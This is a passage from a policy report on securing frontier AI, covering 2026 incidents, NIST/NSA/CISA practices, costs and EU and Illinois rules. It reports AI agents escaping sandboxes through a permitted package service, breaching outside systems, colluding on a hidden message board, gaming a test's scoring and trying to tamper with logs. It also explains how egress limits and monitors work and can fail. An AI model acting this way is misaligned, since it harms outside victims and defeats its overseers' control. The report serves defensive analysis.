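OpenAI's network restrictions, by contrast, were in place. The agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, but they could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages and could itself connect to the internet. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but it failed because the service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about.

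A firm can plan for flaws it doesn't yet know about. A designer following the NSA's advice would ask what happens if the one permitted service fails, and would put another barrier, or at least an alarm, behind it. An inspector who checked only for an allowlist (a list of permitted connections, with everything else blocked) might have approved OpenAI's system in June.

OpenAI also had warnings. By its account, an agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. The team also saw an agent using the package service to leave messages for other agents. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know the significance of either observation. They removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to greater privileges, and rebuilt the service by 8 July. Agents regained internet access the same day. OpenAI's security alert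 came on 19 July, 54 days after the first access and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The disclosure of 21 July described the test environment as "highly isolated" and didn't mention the observations from May.

Outside investigators confirmed part of this. Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers,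 and tried to tamper with logs. The Five Eyes agencies had warned of log tampering in May, when they recommended that agents have no write access to logs.

Anthropic's incidents had a much simpler cause. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's live systems. These involved six runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several break-ins at that rate, though it would be an excellent record for most software.

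All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, so machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that outside computers installed. In a similar OpenAI case, also with Irregular, a made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

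SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly warns against confusing these cases with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had a barrier that failed, whereas everyone at Irregular believed in a barrier that didn't exist. NIST's general catalogue has long included a control for this, SC-07(5), which requires a system to refuse all network traffic except what the organisation has specifically allowed. Telling a model that it is offline does not meet that requirement. The control is part of the moderate baseline, so NIST already expects firms to have it. A tester could have checked for it before the first run by trying to open an ordinary website from the test machine.

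The cases fall short of different recommendations:

| Case | What was in place | Recommendation it fell short of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | Isolated machines with one permitted service | Assume a breach; detect and contain it quickly (NSA, 2024) |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests at Irregular | An environment that both sides took to be offline | Refuse network traffic by default (NIST's SC-07(5)) |
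| Google's tests | Not clear from the available accounts | Tell affected parties promptly (October 2026 practices) |

Google's case is the hardest to assess. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga writes that Google's Gemini model breached three companies in May and that Google took about four months to confirm it. He writes mainly about the delay, so the table can name only a recommendation on notification, which the agencies published after the event. He lists Meta as a fourth company with such incidents but doesn't describe any of them.

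The Coder executive believes a properly configured sandbox would have made the Hugging Face incident very different. That is plausible for the cases at Irregular. For OpenAI's own tests, it depends on what "properly" means, because the sandbox could have scored highly for separating the agents from their host machines while the shared package service remained the weak point.

### The ten practices of October 2026

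On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies define an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the official American name for AI) as one in which one or more agents take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, and thereby get around an operator's limits or undermine human oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary security incident. The agencies also define near-misses as events that could foreseeably have become such an incident, according to National Law Review. These definitions would have given OpenAI's staff a name for what they saw in May, and perhaps a form for reporting it.

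The practices follow five stages, and each has an obvious counterpart in OpenAI's July:

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Least privilege; a strict allowlist, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway | One permitted service, which could itself reach the internet |
| Detect | Monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network | No reasoning monitor on the tests |
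| Respond | Shutdown of the agents involved; a pause for similar ones; preservation of evidence | A rebuilt service, then a restart of the tests |
| Recover | No restart until the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it | Internet access for agents again on the day of the rebuild |
| Report | Notice to affected parties, government and, where appropriate, the public | Public disclosure on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's |

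The close match is unsurprising because the agencies wrote the practices after a summer of such incidents. They also received comments from members of a working group in NIST's consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The match doesn't show that the practices would stop a new kind of failure.

Some of the advice is concrete enough to test. An engineer can place a "canary", a decoy that no agent should touch, outside the permitted area and set an alarm on it. She can also confirm that an agent's account has no access to the monitoring logs, and replay the record of an old incident to see whether the new monitor reacts. The agencies recommend that operators expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations "frequently", which is more useful for design than ETSI's demand that systems withstand attacks.

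Other parts are still vague. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that senior leaders should let a run start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk, but a careless leader can easily meet that standard. The definition of an incident also lets organisations decide what "significant" means, and they have an interest in reading it narrowly.

The most original recommendation is about how to recover when an agent breaks out of containment during training. If the developer penalises every run in which a monitor caught a breakout, the model may learn to stay contained, but it may also learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore want developers to recover in a way that neither rewards breakouts nor makes them harder to detect. This is sensible, but how to do it is close to an open research problem.

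National Law Review calls the practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of AI agents, but the Five Eyes guidance of May came earlier. CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, makes the better claim that they are the US government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. The practices remain voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable. The agencies want firms to keep model weights, reasoning records and refused actions as evidence after an incident, while privacy rules may require firms to delete some of the same material. National Law Review advises companies to resolve this conflict in advance.

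### The victims outside the laboratory

The Mitiga executive objects that the practices help the wrong people. By his account, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and his own tally is probably over 80. About half reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face, a security vendor or an Australian government health portal. None of those organisations was training or testing an agent when it was hit. Tens of thousands of firms use products from a handful of leading AI developers, and he thinks those firms learn little from the practices about protecting themselves.

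His criticism is partly unfair. The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. They also acknowledge that the practices may apply to firms that deploy such agents. But the practices don't cover what victims should do when notified, or how they could detect an intruding agent before then. That omission matters because, according to SC Media, two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

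If notification comes late, the victim may also have already deleted the evidence. TechRadar's contributor reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Many firms delete their access logs after 90 days. Both cases fall within that period, but a victim notified on day 84 has only six days to copy its logs. Google's four months would have exceeded the 90 days.

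His complaint about monitoring is stronger. The agencies list the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network as places to monitor, but leave out the identity layer, the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other people's systems. An email service's log of an agent's requests is useful because the agent can't write to it. He wants every agent to have its own identity with short-lived credentials, as in the expenses example. Elsewhere, the agencies do tell developers to revoke any credentials an agent has used. Mitiga sells security services, and some of his ten proposals would create work for such firms, but the proposal for separate identities follows from the ordinary principle of least privilege.

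The agencies' definition of an incident causes a further difficulty. It excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection or a hidden backdoor in the model, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. The distinction is useful to developers, since a model that obeys an attacker needs a different repair from one that acts without instruction. But the damage to the victim is the same, and in the first hours nobody may know whether an attacker was involved. The distinction can also be unclear, as in the July incident, when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's machines and went ahead after another agent had posted "GO". The agencies presumably didn't mean other agents in the same test when they wrote about an "adversarial source", but the agent was following an instruction.

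NIST intends to do more for everyone else. More than 400 people attended its workshop in May, and its report, NIST IR 8621, lists the gaps they identified. Ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may not detect a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that holds credentials for several other services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same model can act differently the second time. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants also wanted contracts that make vendors responsible for reporting incidents.

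The problem with AI incident response is more that the guidance is vague than that it is neglected, since a hospital writing a response plan for its AI systems has little to copy. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover attacks involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunctions. NIST also plans guidance on logging and a standing group of practitioners who share lessons. The plan has no deadlines, and NIST's AI control overlays are already late.

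### What public data cannot show

Nobody can calculate an overall failure rate from these incidents, partly because the total depends on what counts as one incident. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in a single exercise, so what looks like several incidents at two companies could equally be one incident at their supplier. The counts of 30 and 80 come from the same author. A rate also requires the number of runs. Anthropic published the number it had reviewed, which gives a rate of one in 23,500.

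The public record also depends on which developers have searched for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and some of the victims had noticed nothing. A developer that has never searched its records has nothing to disclose and may look safer than one that has. Companies also don't publish reports when a sandbox stops an attempt, so the incidents can't show how often a strict allowlist or a monitored gateway works.

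The developers of the most capable models are also unlike most firms. They gave very strong models hacking tasks with some safeguards deliberately turned off. An accounts department whose agent files expenses faces much less risk of this kind and more from a forged receipt or an instruction hidden in an email. Lowenstein Sandler was right to caution in July that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. The later disclosures make a pattern among leading developers more likely, but they aren't evidence about banks or hospitals.

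OpenAI is also unsure of the causes. It suspects that its training had rewarded some of the probing behind the break-in, and it believes that agents learned unauthorized communication from training in which they were supposed to cooperate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The observations in May, the first rebuild decisions and the agents' later entry into OpenAI's own research cluster mostly fall outside those dates, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

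METR wants independent investigators to examine such explanations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would try to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff had at OpenAI.

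## What people, money and time does implementation take?

An engineering measure that takes one sentence to describe may need several professions to build. The egress limit, for example, is among the simplest ways to protect model weights, and its core could be a single device that counts outgoing bits. Most of the work is deciding where to put the device, how low to set the limit, and what to do when the device raises an alarm.

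### The people behind one egress limit

Network engineers have to find every route out of the system, because a cap on outbound data on the main network leaves the other routes open. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, lists the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels. Anthropic reported in 2025 that building its first limits had forced it to understand how data left its internal systems, and that this also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

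The researchers who run the models know how much of the outbound traffic is necessary and how much can wait. Suppose a cluster normally sends out 40 Mbit/s, with short peaks of 200 Mbit/s. An engineer who wanted to avoid complaints would cap outbound traffic at 200 Mbit/s. Between peaks, a thief could then use the spare 160 Mbit/s to copy a one-trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in about 14 hours. If the researchers queue their output so that the total never exceeds 50 Mbit/s, the engineer can lower the cap to that level. The thief then has only 10 Mbit/s to spare and needs about nine days. The thief could go faster by crowding out the researchers' traffic, but they would notice.

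The cap requires hardware suppliers because Thiergart and colleagues want it built into hardware, and a developer that rents machines can't install a device in somebody else's building. Other protections for weights also draw on knowledge from several firms. The agenda for NIST's (2026) workshop on AI data centres lists speakers from the chip designer Qualcomm, the network supplier Cisco, the computer maker HPE and Amazon's cloud division, as well as RAND and the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force divided its roughly 100 technical members into five working groups, on machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff.

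Testers then try to get a dummy file out, first over the main network and then by every other route the engineers listed. Someone with the authority to cut the connection also has to be on duty at night. SL5, the highest security level, requires two authorised people to be present at all times. At a site that operates around the clock, that comes to 336 hours a week, or nine people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays. The company would also have to rescreen people in the top tier every 13 months, and its insider-threat programme would need lawyers, human resources staff and building security as well as engineers.

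### How scarce are the specialists?

The Coalition for Secure AI wants security chiefs and AI leaders to work in pairs, because security staff who don't understand the AI work write rules that nobody can use. It also describes a new discipline, "MLSecOps", that combines machine learning with security operations. Its account of the skills firms lack comes from experienced people, but contains no figures for vacancies, salaries or qualified staff. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many people are trained in both machine learning and security, so claims about the size of the shortage are impressions.

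Anthropic provides some evidence of the staff time needed, although it concerns the quality of training more than security. Its models learn partly by trial and reward in simulated tasks called environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

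The same document contains the best public figure on staff. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It disclosed this on 31 August 2026, after the summer's incidents, but the effort began in early April and most teams had finished by early summer. Some researchers also moved temporarily from training new models to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

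Anthropic's use of product engineers suggests that much of the work doesn't need rare specialists. The effort reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights, made computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, and removed old configurations and shared services. A capable software engineer can do these things under the direction of someone who understands the threats. A firm may therefore need only a few people with both kinds of training, provided that it is willing to interrupt other work. Anthropic also admits that the effort overlooked its model evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran, and its three break-ins happened there. More engineers would not have helped unless someone had included those evaluations in the effort.

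Automation may ease the shortage of testers. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with human entrants in its bounty programme for breaking the filters against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programme took weeks to months. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of testing, such as finding a forgotten management network. Filters are easy to attack automatically because the attacker can try thousands of wordings and score the answers.

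### What the measures cost

Few security measures have a published price, and the figures that exist measure different things.

| Item | Published cost | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Includes the data centres themselves |
| One year's delay to a 100-megawatt US data centre | More than $500 million | Describes delay in general, not delay for security |
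| Anthropic's hardening effort of 2026 | About 150 product engineers, plus researchers | No sum of money |
| Error correction on Nvidia's A6000 | 6.25% of memory, and some speed | One type of processor |
| CaMeL, the defence against prompt injection | 25 to 51 percentage points of completed tasks | One benchmark, five models |
| Filters on Claude Opus 4 | "Moderate" extra computing | No number |
| An isolated network for AI research | No public figure | Anthropic has built a prototype to measure it |
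| An egress limit | No public figure | |

The largest estimate comes from Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. He gives no breakdown, so the extra cost of security is unknown. Much of the sum would pay for ordinary buildings, power and chips, since any large AI data centre costs billions. Nevo also recommends starting with small pilot sites, partly to solve design problems before anyone commits to the full cost.

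If Anthropic's 150 engineers each spent 12 weeks on the work, and each cost the company $500,000 a year, their time cost about $17 million. Anthropic published neither the weeks per engineer nor the annual cost, so both are assumptions. The total leaves out the researchers and whatever the postponed features would have earned. Those lost earnings are probably the larger omission, but an outsider can't estimate them.

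The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and estimates that opening one year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. If the loss were spread evenly over the year, a three-month delay to fit shielding would cost about $125 million, many times the payroll of Anthropic's effort. Companies therefore have a strong reason to accept security measures that staff can add later and to resist those that delay construction. However, IAPS found that adding security afterwards is usually harder and more expensive than designing it in, and sometimes impossible.

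Some measures mainly slow the system down. NVIDIA explains that in confidential computing a chip normally proves its identity once, at start-up, so the check doesn't slow individual requests, but sending work to the chip securely can add a delay. NVIDIA is describing its own product, so buyers should measure the delay with their own models.

An isolated network makes researchers' work less convenient, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Anthropic built prototype environments and ran its own workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but its update of 19 October doesn't include the result. The prototypes left out the physical security that an SL5 site would need, so the unpublished figure would understate the loss at such a site.

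Limiting the system to one job avoids some of the cost. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that only run finished models and could reach SL5 with existing technology. They would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the critical parts work as designed. Operators would have to accept limited connections, restricted entry and fixed software, so a research team that changes its code every day couldn't work there. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

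### Three implementers compared

A leading AI developer, a large firm that uses a model through an API, and a small company can apply very different parts of the same guidance.

| | Leading AI developer | Large firm using an API | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can apply itself | Access rules for weights, signed code, blocked outbound traffic, monitoring of training | Agents' permissions and identities, logs, approval of payments | An inventory, separate accounts, safe file formats, permissions for a few agents |
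| Depends on suppliers for | Chip features, cloud partners' buildings and staff, outside evaluators' test systems | Protection of the weights, padding of traffic, the model's own resistance to attack | The same, and most settings in its cloud and software |
| Main help available | RAND's levels, the SL5 draft, NIST's drafts | Guidelines by role, the CIS guides, contract terms | Safe defaults, free lists of controls, open-source tools |

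The leading developer controls the most but still relies on other companies. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, even though such companies also supply the cloud services on which AI developers run their models. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is falling short without seeing its partners' controls, but the promise does depend on measures in buildings Anthropic doesn't own. A developer that builds its own sites depends less on other companies but takes on new duties. As its own data-centre construction grew, Anthropic added goals for physical security and the security of the machines, with a target date of July 2027.

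The large firm has no access to the weights, so it has to ask the supplier how they are protected. The coalition warns that ordinary security questionnaires omit the important questions, such as how the supplier manages versions of open models, what it does when a model produces harmful output, and whether it documents the model's limitations. Even with the answers, the customer can see little of what the supplier actually does. A large customer may be able to insist on terms about notification, which participants in NIST's workshop on incidents wanted.

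Some of the large firm's risk comes from its own staff. Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with debugging. The supplier was not at fault, and protecting the model's weights would not have prevented this. Samsung could address the problem itself by blocking the public service, training its staff, or giving them an approved tool under a contract that protects the code. When a large firm builds agents, it can use the CSA's guidelines for application providers and the CIS guides, and it usually has people to read them.

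A small company has fewer systems, which makes some controls easier. One person can write a table of permissions for a single expenses agent in an afternoon, whereas a bank with hundreds of agents needs an organised programme to do the same. But a small company may have no security specialist, so it depends on the defaults set by its software and cloud providers. It benefits from OpenAI's padding and PyTorch's restrictions on loading files, even if nobody there knows that either exists. When a default is unsafe, or a cloud provider doesn't offer a security setting, nobody at the company is likely to notice.

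Free guidance helps less than its quantity suggests. RAND publishes separate lists of controls for firms that run their own machines and firms that rent them, so a small company that rents can skip advice about hardware it doesn't have. The lists include training staff to recognise manipulative messages, which almost any firm can do. They also include homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, which needs a cryptographer to set up and is still far too slow for running large language models. A firm without specialists also needs to know how hard each control is to apply. Sotiropoulos's British guide is more useful here because it adjusts its examples to an organisation's size.

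There seems to be no credible estimate of what a small company spends on implementing AI security guidance. Mitch, Malone and colleagues, writing for RAND, warn that strict requirements could keep small firms out of the market. Without an estimate, nobody can say at what point that would happen.

### Buildings take years and models change in months

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says it probably takes about three years to go from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer in the United States, as quoted in Ambition Capital's investment newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*. He was complaining about American slowness, so he had a reason to choose a high number. At that speed, a site begun at the end of 2026 would open at the end of 2029, when the period that Thiergart and colleagues set for reaching SL5 ends. Most of the sites that could meet the date must therefore already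 be under construction, and their owners may have to add shielding to finished walls.

Chips have a similar deadline, called tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A developer that asks for better memory protection after tapeout has to wait for the next generation of chips, however much it is willing to pay.

Drafting guidance usually takes one to two years. The British government published its Code of Practice 14 months after the 2023 guidelines, and ETSI adopted the European Standard just over two years after them. NIST's overlays are on a similar schedule, and Guo and Tomlinson had only reached a first public draft on AI data centres by July 2026. Shorter texts can appear much faster, and the ten practices on runaway agents came out 12 weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. The agencies could move quickly because their advice was voluntary, covered failures that had just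 happened, and didn't need a vote by national standards bodies.

Models change much faster than that, and the assets worth stealing lose their value within a building's lifetime. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND reports that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for the three years it takes to build a data centre, the same performance would need about one twenty-third of the computing power by the time the site opened. Many firms could then cheaply train a model as good as the one whose weights a thief stole today, and the site would be protecting the weights of models that nobody has designed yet.

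Measures that don't depend on the model need less upkeep. An egress limit or a rule that two people must approve access works for any set of weights, although engineers have to recalculate the limit when models get smaller. A filter trained on last year's attacks needs constant work. Plans can also change often. Anthropic's public roadmap had 12 dated updates between April and October 2026, several of which moved, replaced or retired a goal.

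### Why is implementation slow?

A lack of money and staff explains missing security measures better at small companies than at leading developers, though firms themselves would probably cite it first. If money were the main obstacle, the cheapest measures would have spread quickly and the richest firms would have adopted them all. Safetensors is free, yet fewer than half the files in the 2024 Hugging Face count used it. OpenAI had a monitoring tool but didn't connect it to its riskiest tests. Anthropic found 150 engineers within weeks once its leaders decided that security came first.

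Weak incentives explain such cases better. IAPS argues that companies underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm that a breach does to national security or to their competitors. In the IFP essay, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. He adds that a company that spends heavily on security alone falls behind its rivals. If this is right, measures that mainly protect outsiders should lag behind those that protect the company itself, and several do. The cloud provider that rented out Nvidia processors without error correction gained usable memory, while its customers bore the risk. When a chatbot provider refuses to pad its traffic, the risk also falls on its users rather than on the company.

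Anthropic's spring effort partly fits the same pattern, since it protected the company's own weights and systems but missed the outside evaluations, where the harm fell on third parties. A simple oversight could have had the same result, though, and one company's case isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

The argument that incentives are weak rests mostly on economic reasoning, not measurement, and both IAPS and Nevo use it to call for government action. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created them believed that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate protection. Regulators in very different industries thus reached the same opinion, but that doesn't show how much protection the market would have produced.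 Weak commercial incentives also can't be the only cause of poor security. IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach high-security government systems, whose owners face no commercial pressure.

The complaint about too many frameworks has the least evidence. The coalition wants frameworks to converge because teams lose time reconciling terms, for example when NIST's "Model Security" overlaps with "ML Attack Staging" in ATLAS. Firms that have to answer several questionnaires do face extra work, but nobody has measured how much. The failures of summer 2026 had little to do with confusion between documents, since the frameworks agree on the old advice to refuse network traffic by default and watch for intruders. Some areas have too few standards, and IAPS found none written specifically for AI data centres.

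Unsolved technical problems account for much of the delay at the top of the scale. No model reliably ignores injected instructions, and no software recognises every poisoned document, however much an organisation spends. IAPS adds that independent researchers struggle to study how AI chips leak secrets through power use or radio emissions, because manufacturers keep the designs private. Engineers long ago solved the technical problems behind ordinary measures such as access rules and safe file formats.

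Technical difficulty and scarce staff can also reinforce each other. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its prototype of an isolated research network from 15 May to 30 September and moved the staff to a long list of smaller improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The decision was probably sensible, since intruders look for the weakest point. But a better-staffed security team might have finished the smaller improvements already and avoided the delay.

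## Who checks the controls, and should guidance be binding?

Anthropic announced that it had postponed its isolated network, but outsiders could not have discovered the delay on their own or checked whether the smaller improvements worked. Most public knowledge about security inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can learn more in several ways, each of which misses things that another might catch.

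| Kind of check | What an outsider learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company claims to follow a document | Everything the company got wrong or left out |
| Document review | The company has written the control down | Whether anybody built it |
| Conformity assessment | The system meets the requirements of a standard | Dangers the standard doesn't cover |
| Audit | Staff followed the procedures over a period | Faults that leave no trace in the records |
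| Attack testing | A particular attack failed on a particular day | Attacks nobody tried, and later changes |

ETSI adopted its AI security standard in December 2025. ETSI refers conformity assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, but a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, still listed that document as in development. A firm could therefore claim to meet the standard before assessors had a common way to check.

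ETSI had already written such a method for internet-connected consumer devices, and Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* compares that method with the EU's plans for AI. The method includes conceptual tests, in which the assessor checks the manufacturer's description of the device against the requirement, and functional tests, in which the assessor tests the device itself. An assessor could do both for the AI standard's provision on publishing hashes. But to assess "proportionate protections", the assessor has to accept the firm's threat model or replace it, and two assessors may choose differently.

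ETSI (2026) argues that checking an AI system at a single point in time is no longer sufficient, because developers keep updating and retraining these systems. If a bank retrains its fraud model every night, for example, an annual audit covers only one of the year's 365 versions. ETSI's specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment.

### A control that passes on paper

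The expenses agent from the earlier example signs in with a credential that lasts an hour. Suppose an assessor reads the company's policy, which contains the one-hour rule, and the sign-in service's configuration file, which sets the limit at 3,600 seconds. An auditor then checks six months of sign-in records and finds that every credential had the right limit. Both would report that the control is in place.

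At nine in the morning, a tester uses a new credential to connect to the email service and leaves the connection open. At noon the service is still delivering new messages, because it checks the credential's expiry time only when a program connects. A thief with that credential could have read the receipts mailbox all day. Every document was accurate, and the sign-in service worked as the policy described. The fault was in the email service, which the policy's author had assumed would enforce the time limit.

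The tester would miss other faults. An attack test on a current employee's agent won't reveal, for example, that nobody closes an agent's account when the employee it works for leaves. An auditor could find this in an hour by comparing the list of former employees with the list of active agent accounts.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. The attacks it lists include data poisoning and inputs crafted to mislead a model. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is as vague as ETSI's "proportionate", but under the Act a regulator can disagree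 with a firm's interpretation and fine it.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the supporting standards weren't ready. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards bodies, are responsible for the one on AI cybersecurity, numbered prEN 18282 in draft. ETSI's standard is separate, so a firm that meets all 72 of its provisions gets no such presumption under the AI Act.

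Standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products in general, have moved faster. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had started the approval process for 17 of them. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first European standard supporting the Act appeared on 18 November, about a year before the Act fully applies.

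Even when Article 15 of the AI Act applies, most providers of recruitment software will carry out their own conformity assessment. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need one. A regulator can still inspect the paperwork afterwards.

A code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 gives the detail for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside attackers other than states. This goal roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device and location that stores them, which settles two points that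 ETSI left to the engineer. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It warned in 2025 that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. Such a request is a document review, so it would not have revealed the fault in the email service, although a company that answers falsely risks a fine. Testing will take longer to organise, and The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission expects an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity to be working in 2027.

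### Audits in Illinois, registration in New York

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to regulate the largest AI developers, and the first to require outside audits. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028 these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

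The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights, but the law doesn't set a level of protection. The auditor checks whether the developer has written the required framework and follows it. A company that promised a hardware egress limit and didn't build one would therefore have a deviation in its report, while a company that promised only "access controls" might not. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although they must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and a vague explanation would be public.

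The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These restrictions are sensible, since an auditor's notes on weight security would be valuable to a thief. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits, so an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but the Act doesn't require security engineers.

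The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Under the Senate text, the Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted copy, though the developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. Redactions for security reasons will be heaviest in the part about protecting model weights, so outsiders may learn least about that part, even though it is where they most need an auditor.

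The law's definition of an incident is narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but in the Senate text the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy service copied a model without causing such harm, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell the state. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a borderline case. It caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, had done so outside a test meant to provoke this, and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe by doing so. The agents did try to tamper with logs, but whether the incident met the other conditions is debatable.

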